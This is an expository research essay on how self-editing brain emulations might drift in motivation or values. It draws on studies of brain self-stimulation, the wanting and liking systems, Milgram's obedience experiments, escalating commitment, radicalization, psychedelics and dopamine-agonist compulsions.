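In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats and let each rat press a lever to send current through its own brain. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in 75 to 92% of half-minute intervals when it worked and in 6 to 21% when it was disconnected. The notes also report that two rats with electrodes in another region never pressed the lever while the current was on. Olds and Milner called their control over the septal rats "extreme", as quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

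*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described even more persistent behaviour. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach the lever, rats would cross a grid that gave them more painful shocks than rats unfed for 24 hours would endure for food. Rats pressed less persistently when the electrode was at some other sites. One with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

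Olds also used a maze to test whether the rats wanted the current or pressed the pedal compulsively because they were shut in a small box with it. On the first day, hungry rats took more than 100 seconds on average to make their first run to the pedal. By the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds, although they had not yet received any stimulation that day. The desire had lasted overnight, and a similar desire could persist after an emulation decided to undo an edit.

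The human evidence comes from a few patients who were already ill. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) described a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, with a long history of suicidal depression. They stimulated the septal region of his brain to try to change his sexual orientation, which doctors now regard as unethical. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he once stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours. He protested each time someone took the device away.

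The other well-known patient was a 48-year-old woman who discovered that an electrode implanted to relieve her chronic pain also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the medical report, which says that when her use was heaviest, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged for limits on her access to the device but soon demanded it back. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) concluded that her case established the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation.

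Her case is the more troubling of the two for a self-editing emulation, because she saw what was happening and still could not keep to her decision to stop. She at least had other people who could keep the device from her. But one case can't show how often this would happen, and an experiment with mice suggests that it would not happen to everyone.

In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and colleagues let mice use light to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. When the stimulation also brought electric shocks, only some of the mice continued. In a later, similar experiment, about 60% did. The mice in the 2018 study were genetically identical, and Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the researchers could not yet explain why they behaved differently. Pain tolerance doesn't seem to be the reason, since *Cell-type specific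 synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* notes that earlier tests found no difference in pain sensitivity between the two groups. General eagerness doesn't seem to be the reason either, since *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* found the same split in mice that had been willing to work about equally hard for the stimulation. An emulation that stimulated its own reward circuitry might likewise be unable to tell in advance whether it would stop.

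Pascoli and colleagues also found that the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum had become permanently stronger in the mice that continued. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had stopped, those mice began pressing compulsively. Weakening the connections in the mice that had continued had the opposite effect.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a self-edit, because the researchers switched a compulsion on and off by changing particular synapses. An emulation might be able to cure itself of a compulsion this way in an afternoon. But an emulation that strengthened the same synapses, hoping to become more persistent at work, might give itself a compulsion instead.

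### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge doubts that most of the electrodes in these experiments gave much pleasure, although people often describe the experiments as showing what unlimited pleasure would do to a mind. He distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. Dopamine mainly drives wanting, while liking depends on much smaller areas, including one that takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a region near the septal area that is heavily involved in motivation.

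The first evidence for this came from rats, which still made the facial expressions that normally accompany a sweet taste after Berridge and a colleague destroyed almost all the dopamine neurons in the relevant pathways. In another experiment, an electrode made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but their expressions suggested they enjoyed the taste no more than before, and perhaps less. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that a drug that raises dopamine in people doesn't increase their ratings of pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge after a dose of amphetamine predicts how much people want more of the drug far better than it predicts how much they like it.

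Some patients with modern electrodes in the nucleus accumbens couldn't tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched it on for one man in Cologne, he noticed no change but remarked that he had never visited the city's cathedral, and he went there the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years.

On this account, B-19 kept pressing because each press made him want the next one. BBC's *The science of addiction* overstates this when it says that he didn't seem to enjoy the experience at all. Moan and Heath wrote that he reported pleasure and euphoria. Berridge doubts this because they never quoted him saying so, but a missing quotation doesn't prove that he felt nothing. The woman with the thalamic electrode also seems to have found the stimulation pleasurable, at least at first. The better-supported claim is that compulsive pressing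 is not in itself evidence of pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, likewise concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

An emulation that wanted to enjoy its life more could edit the system that produces wanting instead of the one that produces enjoyment. If it turned up dopamine, it might pursue things harder without enjoying them more, and the disappointment could lead it to turn the dopamine up again. It might not even recognise the mistake, because intense wanting can be exciting enough to be mistaken for pleasure. An emulation that understood both systems might instead reduce a craving and keep the enjoyment.

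### Feeling slightly better, all the time

Few people would choose to spend their lives pressing a lever for pleasure, but Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how small edits could lead someone to a similar state. Someone who can edit their own desires at first finds permanent, perfect satisfaction unappealing. After a bad day, they edit their brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then no longer seems so bad, so they make another small edit. They also envy people who have gone further and are never unhappy.

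As with Gandhi's pills, each edit on this slope is supposed to weaken the objection to the next. Sotala presents the slope as a temptation and offers no evidence that it would work this way. In the simple model above, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't make the emulation value its friends any less, so a better mood would not be enough to start the slide. The edit would also have to make the emulation less bothered by the prospect of losing what it cared about. That is plausible if the edit dulls worry and dissatisfaction, since those feelings are part of why permanent bliss seems repellent. It is less plausible for someone like Charlie, the depressed man in erratio's post, because a man who recovers from depression may well care more about his friends and his work than he did before.

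Koene is more hopeful about small steps. He sees full access to an emulated brain as a chance to attempt "gradual and tentative modifications", even to its reward functions. Small steps give an emulation more chances to notice a problem, but this helps only if it still cares about the problem by then. Competition might keep blissfully idle emulations rare, because they would probably earn too little to pay for their own computing, but this would not help an individual who had already become one.

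### The harm of having the option

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Devil's Offers", a 2008 post, that people might be worse off just because such edits were available. He was discussing a novel by John C. Wright in which citizens can buy almost any change to their minds and nobody may force a cure on them. As MinibearRex (2013) summarised the argument, it is dangerous to live where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can lead to a permanent addiction or a bad edit to one's brain. Avoiding this takes constant willpower, which may not be much fun.

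The danger grows with the length of a life, and an emulation might live for many centuries of subjective time. If someone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each day, the chance of giving in at least once would be about 4% over a year and 97% over a century.

*Harmful Options*, a companion post by Yudkowsky, argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads straight past every enemy to the goal. A player who ignored it would still enjoy the game less. He also draws on research suggesting that too much choice makes people unhappy, but a commenter later pointed to work that found no significant effect. The corridor example doesn't depend on that research. An emulation struggling to repair a friendship might find it harder to keep trying if it knew it could stop caring about the friend in a few seconds.

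Yudkowsky suggested making people work out the neuroscience of dangerous edits for themselves rather than banning every such edit. He hoped that anyone clever enough to make one would also be wise enough not to. Readers reasonably objected that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to repair the damage if it goes wrong, and that people who could ruin their lives in a moment of weakness might also be able to set up lasting protection in a moment of strength. Emulations face a further difficulty because their edits are data. Once one emulation had found a way to give itself bliss, others with similar brains might be able to adapt its work without understanding it.

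### Raising the baseline

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that minds could be far happier without becoming indifferent to everything. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He would raise people's baseline mood and keep the variation around it, so that a bad day would still feel worse than a good one but better than today's best days. These differences would still guide people's choices, as pain and pleasure do now.

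In the simple model, Pearce's proposal corresponds to adding the same amount, say 10, to every reward. The emulation is then better off by 10 whatever it does, and it still prefers spending time with its friends to working. This answers the claim that greater happiness must destroy motivation. It also gives someone on the slippery slope Sotala describes a reason to stop before their preferences disappear.

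But the answer holds only while rewards have room to rise. After a first bonus of 1, an hour with friends gives 1.6 units and an hour of work gives 1.5. A second bonus of 0.5 would bring both to the ceiling of 2, and the emulation would no longer prefer time with friends to work. If the second bonus were 0.7, rest would reach the ceiling too. Repeated often enough, the harmless edit has the same effect as the one that fixes every reward at the maximum, and the distinctions between the most rewarding activities disappear first.

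The emulation could avoid the ceiling by moving the rewards closer together, for example to 1.96 for friends, 1.95 for work and 1.93 for rest. This would preserve their order but shrink the gap in total value between friends and work from 1 to 0.1. A perfect chooser would still always pick friends, but real choices are noisy. Under one common model of noisy choice, the emulation's chance of picking friends over work would fall from 73% to about 52%. Pearce's gradients therefore have to preserve large enough differences between rewards, as well as their order.

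The emulation would also have to raise every reward by the same amount. If an edit to its mood accidentally raised the reward for work by 0.2 more than the reward for friendship, the emulation would end up preferring work, just as if it had changed its priorities deliberately. It could check for this by comparing its choices before and after the edit. The comparison would miss preferences that seldom affect what it does, such as how much it would sacrifice for a friend in an emergency.

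## Step-by-step radicalization and escalating commitment in people

Psychologists have led volunteers by small steps to do things that almost nobody expected of them, and some people seem to enter violent movements in a similar way. This is the closest human evidence on whether small steps can lead someone to accept a change they would have refused all at once. It supports claims about emulations only by analogy, since none of these people could edit their brains. Several of the best-known findings are also weaker than their reputation suggests.

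### Fifteen volts at a time

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men in and around New Haven for a supposed study of memory. Each man had to punish another volunteer's mistakes with electric shocks, using a machine whose 30 switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The other volunteer was an actor who received no shocks. Whenever a participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm prompts. Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts, although none of the 14 psychology students Milgram had asked for predictions expected more than 3 people in 100 to do so.

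The men seem to have responded more to what happened in the next room than to the number on the switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the actor first pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315, and nine of the 14 men who quit did so straight after one of those two shocks. Nobody who went past 375 volts quit. These stopping points only partly fit the common explanation that someone who has just given 210 volts has no good reason to refuse 225. A series of self-edits might include nothing as noticeable as the pounding.

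Grzyb and Doliński (2017) acknowledged in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that no experiment had yet demonstrated the small-step explanation of obedience. In a direct test published the year before, they asked some people to give a 150-volt shock straight away, and did not find that working up to it produced more obedience. But in their 2017 experiment, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. If obedience at that level is normally so high, gradual steps could not raise it much.

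Milgram's other variants help to separate the steps from the pressure to climb them.

| Who called for stronger shocks | Participants who gave every shock |
|---|---|
| The experimenter | 65% |
| Another supposed volunteer, with the experimenter out of the room | 20% |
| Nobody (the participant chose each level) | 2.5% |

These variants differed in other ways too, and only 20 people took part in the second, but all of them offered the same 30 small steps, and almost nobody went to the highest voltage on their own. That is only mildly reassuring about an emulation that edits itself with nobody urging it on, because Milgram's participants gained nothing from a higher voltage, whereas an emulation would want whatever each edit offered.

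Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009 with 70 people. For ethical reasons, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, because 79% of the people who passed that point in a comparable version of Milgram's study had gone on to the end. In Burger's main condition, 70% of 40 people were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the old proportion still held, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts. Milgram's famous 65% is also high for his own work. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 people, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock.

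Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants kept going. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that obedient participants identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. They note that participants tended to continue when he told them the experiment required it, but usually refused when he told them they had no choice. After Milgram explained the purpose of the research, one participant replied that he was happy to have been of service. If this reading is right, an emulation could keep editing itself without orders from anyone, as long as it believed the edits served a good cause.

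Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, think the evidence for this reading is very weak. They argue that the last phrase failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave, and they cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a marketing test. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, had 70 people take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on command. Those who identified more with the experimenter disobeyed about as often as the rest. The sample was large enough to detect a big difference but could have missed a modest one.

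The newest evidence comes from Milgram's tapes. According to Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against the five steps participants were supposed to follow for each shock. None of the fully obedient participants followed them throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Participants who eventually quit broke it in 30.6% of theirs. Some of that gap may be because violations became more common later in the session, after the quitters had gone. But people devoted to a memory experiment would presumably have tried to keep the memory test valid.

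Fear of confrontation explains some of Milgram's results better than escalating commitment does. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his conditions in which an average of 54.61% of participants completed the series of shocks when stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, compared with 11.25% when stopping didn't require open defiance. An emulation editing itself alone would not face this kind of confrontation.

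### Small favours, bad investments and growing lies

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving about two weeks before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Few later experiments found such a large effect. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the effect was real but small, and that nearly half of the studies had found either no effect or the opposite one.

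One explanation for escalating commitment is that the first act changes how people see themselves. According to commitment theory, as *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* describes it, people feel committed by an act only if they felt free to refuse and had no outside reason for it. An emulation that edits itself freely should therefore be more committed to further edits than one that does so only to keep its job.

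In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose one division to fund and then learned that it had done poorly. They gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students whose division had done well, or who had inherited someone else's choice, gave roughly $9 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people spend more on a failing choice to prove that it was sound. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues supported personal responsibility as one of many causes. An emulation disappointed by an edit to its motivation might, for the same reason, conclude that the edit had been too small.

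Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in 2009 that people also overlook gradual misconduct by others. Their participants checked somebody else's estimates of the money in a jar, and were more likely to approve inflated estimates if the inflation had grown gradually than if it had appeared suddenly. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. The 2009 result therefore needs independent support.

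The independent evidence is mixed. In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues found that people cheated more when the reward for cheating grew step by step. But in four experiments on bribery, published in 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they could work up to it through smaller ones. They suggest that a single bad act may be easier to excuse than a long run of them. So gradual steps don't always lead people further than one big step, and the difference may depend on whether each small step feels like a fresh offence, which most self-edits probably wouldn't.

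In a 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues, participants advised a partner about how much money was in a glass jar, and in some rounds they would earn more if they misled the partner. Among 80 people, lies that benefited the liar grew as the rounds went on, while lies that benefited only the partner did not. In the 25 who did the task in a brain scanner, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to their own dishonesty. A bigger fall in its response predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. This result is the closest human parallel to Gandhi's chain of pills, but it is a correlation in 25 people over a single session, and a weaker amygdala response doesn't necessarily mean that lying troubled them less.

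### Steps into political violence

In 2008 Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko listed twelve mechanisms that draw individuals, groups and whole populations into political violence. One is a slippery slope, in which a radical group gives a newcomer small jobs, then riskier and more violent ones as it comes to trust him. The newcomer looks for reasons to justify what he has already done, and those reasons also justify doing more. McCauley and Moskalenko cite the variant of Milgram's experiment in which another volunteer proposed the shocks and 20% of participants still went up to the maximum. They take this as a sign that small steps have some influence even without an authority.

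Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" (2005) has a ground floor and five floors above it. Most people stay on the ground floor, even if they feel unjustly treated. A few climb as they come to blame an enemy, adopt a group's morality and divide the world into "us" and "them". On each floor they see fewer alternatives. Ragnhild Lygre and colleagues reviewed the research behind the model in 2011 and found support for many of the psychological processes on the individual floors, but little for the idea that people move from one floor to the next in order.

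Ervin Staub described a similar process in his studies of genocide and called it a continuum of destruction. People who harm a group a little come to think less of its members, and this makes greater harm easier. Bystanders who do nothing help make the harm seem acceptable. Staub noticed that kindness can grow in the same way. Some people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust had first agreed to hide someone for a day or two and ended up doing so for years. An emulation might also drift by small steps towards greater generosity.

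Staub's examples of genocide, like most histories of radicalization, begin with cases that ended in violence and trace the steps backward, so they can't show how many people took the same early steps and then stopped. McCauley and Moskalenko later estimated that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. They also pointed out that some people join violent groups without radical opinions, perhaps to follow a friend or find excitement, and adopt the ideology afterwards.

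Not everyone radicalizes gradually, either. McCauley and Moskalenko's list includes people moved by a personal loss, such as Chechen women who became suicide bombers after Russian forces killed members of their families. Haslam and Reicher argue that even Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was an active participant rather than a passive functionary. He believed in the Nazi cause and defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was too soft.

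Gradual escalation is therefore one of several routes into violence, and nobody knows what share of people take it. The evidence supports the claim that small steps can lead some people to do terrible things, but it gives no reason to think that most people who take a first step go that far.

### Four mechanisms, and an emulation on its own

People seem to become more radical or more committed step by step for four reasons: they justify what they have done, get used to it, change who they spend time with, and lose ways of turning back.

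Self-justification needs only a memory of one's own choices, so an emulation copied from a human would probably be prone to it too. How it works in people is less clear than textbooks suggest. The theory of cognitive dissonance says that people change their beliefs to reduce conflict with their actions, and it predicts a larger change in people who felt free to refuse. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published an experiment run by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, in which students wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed. Writing the essay shifted their attitudes towards the policy, but students who felt free to refuse shifted no more than students who didn't.

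An emulation's responses would also fade with repetition, because a faithful model of the brain would include the processes that make them fade. If Garrett and colleagues are right about dishonesty, the emulation's simulated amygdala would respond less and less to its own repeated dishonesty, as a person's does. Unlike a person, the emulation might be able to measure the fading response and turn it back up, but it would have to want to.

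Company may be the strongest of the four factors in the history of political violence, but it matters much less for an emulation on its own. Members of an underground cell hear mostly from one another, and each tries to seem at least as committed as the rest. A solitary emulation avoids this pressure, but it also has no old friend to tell it that it has changed. If it asked for advice from copies of itself that had made the same edits, it would be in a similar position to a member of a cell.

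Practical obstacles make it hard for people to turn back. A militant who has killed someone may face life in prison if he goes home, and a participant in Milgram's laboratory who wanted to stop had to defy an experimenter in the same room. An emulation with a good snapshot can restore its earlier self, which no militant can do, but it could lose the wish to do so.

The largest difference is that in the human cases, action often comes first and values follow, if at all. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their nails into their skin, and Milgram thought that many were acting against their own values. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead, muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", and went on to 450 volts. He acted like someone at the end of the pill chain, though his standards had hardly changed. His case is good evidence that pressure can overcome values, but it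 does little to support the claim that small steps change them.

A self-edit can change an emulation's values before its behavior. The emulation could come to care less about other people before it had treated anyone badly, so there would be no trembling, no victim and no bad deed for a friend to notice. It would also have nothing to justify, which removes one of the reasons people continue. The human evidence may therefore overstate both how much pressure it takes for values to drift and how painful the drift would be for an emulation. None of these studies measured how much each step changed a person's standard for accepting the next one.

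### Why people stop

Milgram's variants suggest that seeing other people refuse is among the most effective ways to help someone refuse. When two actors posing as participants walked out, only 10% of the real participants went on to 450 volts. Burger found that a single example had much less effect. After watching one other person refuse, 63% of his participants were still willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% in his main condition.

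Believing that the victim is in pain probably also makes people more likely to refuse. Gina Perry's reanalysis of Milgram's records, reported in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), found that participants who believed the learner was suffering were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. This is a correlation, and participants who stopped had a reason to remember believing the pain was real, while those who continued had a reason to remember doubting it.

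According to ScienceBlog, the sociologist Matthew Hollander studied recordings of more than 100 participants and identified six ways they resisted the experimenter. Some who resisted in these ways still complied in the end. Similarly, an emulation might record its unease about an edit and then make the edit anyway.

Setting a limit early, or letting someone else decide, can help people stop funding bad investments. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a failing course of action if they had set minimum targets for it in advance, which are similar to a Schelling fence. Staw and colleagues later followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that those that replaced their senior managers were more likely to write off bad loans, presumably because the new managers had not made those loans. This is only partly encouraging for an emulation, because its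 later versions would be new managers in one sense but would remember choosing the earlier edits themselves.

The best evidence on why people leave violent groups comes from their own accounts. In a study published in 2017, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often left because something drove them out than because something better attracted them. They were disillusioned with the group's strategy or actions, had fallen out with its leaders or members, disliked their daily tasks or were exhausted. Fewer said that losing faith in the ideology had been decisive. Memoirs are a biased sample, since the people who write them have survived and want to explain themselves, but the pattern suggests that people often leave violent groups before they change their minds about the cause.

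Most of these reasons for leaving depend on feelings that an emulation could edit. A militant who is worn out and sick of his comrades can't easily make himself feel otherwise, so he may go home. An emulation in the same state might decide that the exhaustion was the problem, edit itself to feel less of it, and stay.

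## Drugs and psychedelics as chosen changes to the mind

People can also change their feelings by acting on the brain directly. A depressed patient takes an antidepressant to feel different, and some healthy people take psychedelics, such as LSD or the psilocybin in magic mushrooms, hoping to see the world differently. These are the nearest existing analogies to a self-edit. Researchers can also randomly assign people to take a drug and measure them before and after, which nobody can do with membership of a violent group.

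### Openness after psilocybin

*Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin* (MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths, 2011) pooled two experiments in which 52 people who had never taken a hallucinogen received a high dose of psilocybin. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which of several sessions would include it. The researchers were mainly interested in openness, the Big Five trait that covers imagination, interest in art and ideas, and tolerance of other people's values. Openness rose by 2.8 points within two months, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The other four traits did not change significantly.

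The whole rise in openness came from the 30 people who reported a complete mystical experience during the session, including a sense of unity and sacredness, while the other 22 hardly changed. The 30 people's scores rose by 5.7 points and were still up 4.2 points about 16 months later. Openness normally falls by about a point a decade, so the lasting rise was equal to about four decades of normal decline. But nobody assigned volunteers to have a mystical experience, and those who had one may already have been readier to change. The average rise among everyone the researchers reached at 16 months was about 2.3 points.

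The volunteers were also unusual. They had answered flyers about psilocybin and states of consciousness and took part without pay, and 90% of them regularly prayed, meditated or attended religious services or discussion groups. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* points out that in the first of the two experiments, the staff told volunteers beforehand that the session could increase their awareness and insight. MacLean and colleagues acknowledge that a 1967 experiment with paid graduate students who had little interest in LSD found no significant change in personality six months after they took it.

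Later studies with comparison groups have found less. Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram*, studied 59 depressed patients. Thirty took two full doses of psilocybin three weeks apart, and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram every day, plus two doses of psilocybin too small to do much. Both groups received psychological support. After six weeks, openness had risen by 0.23 points on a five-point scale with psilocybin and by 0.28 with escitalopram. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, had fallen by 0.63 with psilocybin and by 0.38 with escitalopram. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, although a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. Among the 46 patients who answered again six months later, neuroticism had fallen by almost the same amount in both groups.

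Antidepressants don't usually raise openness, so the psychological support may have caused the rise in both groups. An earlier trial with no control group, *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, found a rise in openness twice as large (0.44 standard deviations against 0.22). Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be because its patients were more severely depressed and because knowing they would get psilocybin raised their hopes.

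In *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues (2026) studied psychedelic use outside the clinic by following Berlin students for a year. Compared with 1,066 students who never used psychedelics, the 102 who tried them for the first time became about 0.19 standard deviations more open and 0.20 less conscientious. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of traits tested. The first-time users also didn't clearly differ from students who had first tried another illegal drug, though that group had only 24 people. If the fall in conscientiousness is real, it is a good example of a side effect that few users would want.

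### Values, beliefs and politics

The most informative trial on values is Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*. It compared a single dose of 10 or 25 milligrams of psilocybin with a placebo in 89 healthy volunteers. The three groups did not differ on any Big Five trait after one week or 12 weeks. But people who had taken psilocybin reported that their values had changed more since the session. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average reported increase in concern for others after 12 weeks was 0.53 on the lower dose and 0.66 on the higher one, compared with 0.15 on placebo. People on psilocybin also reported accepting themselves more and having a stronger sense of purpose.

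The volunteers also filled in questionnaires about empathy and social responsibility before and after taking the drug, and the groups did not differ on these. So people said that they had come to care more about others, but their answers about how much they cared had not changed. Perhaps the questionnaires were too crude to detect a real change. It is at least as likely that people who had just had an extraordinary day, and could tell that they had not taken a placebo, expected to have changed and so reported that they had. Trials of psychedelics nearly always have this problem, because the drug's effects reveal who took it.

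Studies are similarly split on beliefs about the nature of reality. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Respondents moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. They moved towards ideas such as panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. The survey had more than 800 respondents, but the before-and-after comparison covers only 122 of them, and there was no control group. People's beliefs changed more if they had felt emotionally in tune with the group, especially if they tended to conform to their peers, so some of the change may have come from the group rather than the drug.

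Timmermann and colleagues checked the result against a randomised trial of 59 patients, the same trial Weiss and colleagues used, and found a shift with psilocybin but none with escitalopram. The difference between the two drugs only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, questioned 657 people planning to take psilocybin. Afterwards the participants were more inclined to attribute minds to other things, but atheists mostly remained atheists and believers remained believers. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* adds that their metaphysical beliefs changed little or not at all, in contrast to earlier surveys that had questioned people only once, after the experience. One such survey, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New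 Johns Hopkins Study Explores Relationship Between Psychedelics and Consciousness*, covered 1,606 people, all of whom had had a psychedelic experience that changed their beliefs. Because the sample included only such people, it can show the direction of belief changes but not how often they occur.

There is little evidence that psychedelics change people's politics. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reported three studies, and people's agreement with statements such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority" didn't change significantly in any of them. In the randomised study, again the trial of 59 patients, the average score went from 2.24 to 2.21 out of 5 with psilocybin and from 2.18 to 2.12 with escitalopram. An earlier small trial without a control group had found a fall, but its patients began with more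 authoritarian views, so their scores had further to fall. The new studies can't rule out an effect on people like them. In the largest of the new studies, 629 people answered the first questionnaire and only 180 answered the last.

On this evidence, people can feel for months after taking a psychedelic that their values have changed, and the drug may shift some beliefs. Nobody has shown that it reliably changes the values of healthy people. That counts against assuming that a strong intervention in the brain automatically causes large value drift, though an emulation could edit particular circuits, which a psychedelic can't target.

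### Antidepressants and the personality underneath

People who take antidepressants usually want to stop being depressed, and a change in personality may be part of how the drugs work. Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Personality change during depression treatment*, set out to test whether such a change is real or whether patients merely describe themselves differently once they feel better. They assigned 240 depressed patients at random to paroxetine, cognitive therapy or a placebo. To separate personality from mood, they matched each placebo patient with a paroxetine patient whose depression had improved by the same amount. According to The Carlat Report, the paroxetine patients still had 3.5 times as much improvement in neuroticism and 6.8 times as much in extraversion. (Ratios like these can be large simply because the placebo group barely changed.)

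Science News' *Depression medication may offer mood lift via personality shift* reports that the patients whose personalities changed most on paroxetine were less likely to relapse over the following year. GlaxoSmithKline, which makes paroxetine, and the US National Institute of Mental Health helped fund the research. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, also found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did, even after accounting for improvements in patients' psychological symptoms.

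The effect may not extend to people who are well. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a randomised trial in which escitalopram had no major direct effect on neuroticism in healthy people with depressed relatives. However, the trial tested a different drug, and none of the volunteers was very neurotic to begin with, so there may have been little for it to change.

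If Tang and colleagues are right, a patient who agrees to treatment for their mood can end up with a different temperament, though most patients would presumably be pleased with the change. By analogy, an emulation that edited its mood could not be sure that its personality would stay the same.

### When the drug supplies the wish

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine in the brain. Patients take them to move more easily, but some start to gamble.

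Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada and published the results in 2010. Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, reports that 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist had an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the rest. MDedge gives the rates for each disorder:

| Compulsion | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
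|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the survey was large, that interviewers questioned randomly selected clinic patients, and that a manufacturer supported the study. But the researchers assessed each patient only once and did not randomly assign the drug, so patients on agonists might have been more prone to compulsions anyway.

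A French study that followed 411 patients makes this explanation less likely. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that about 45% of them developed an impulse control disorder within five years. The disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use. They also gradually went away after patients stopped taking the agonist, which would not have happened if a fixed trait of the patients had caused them.

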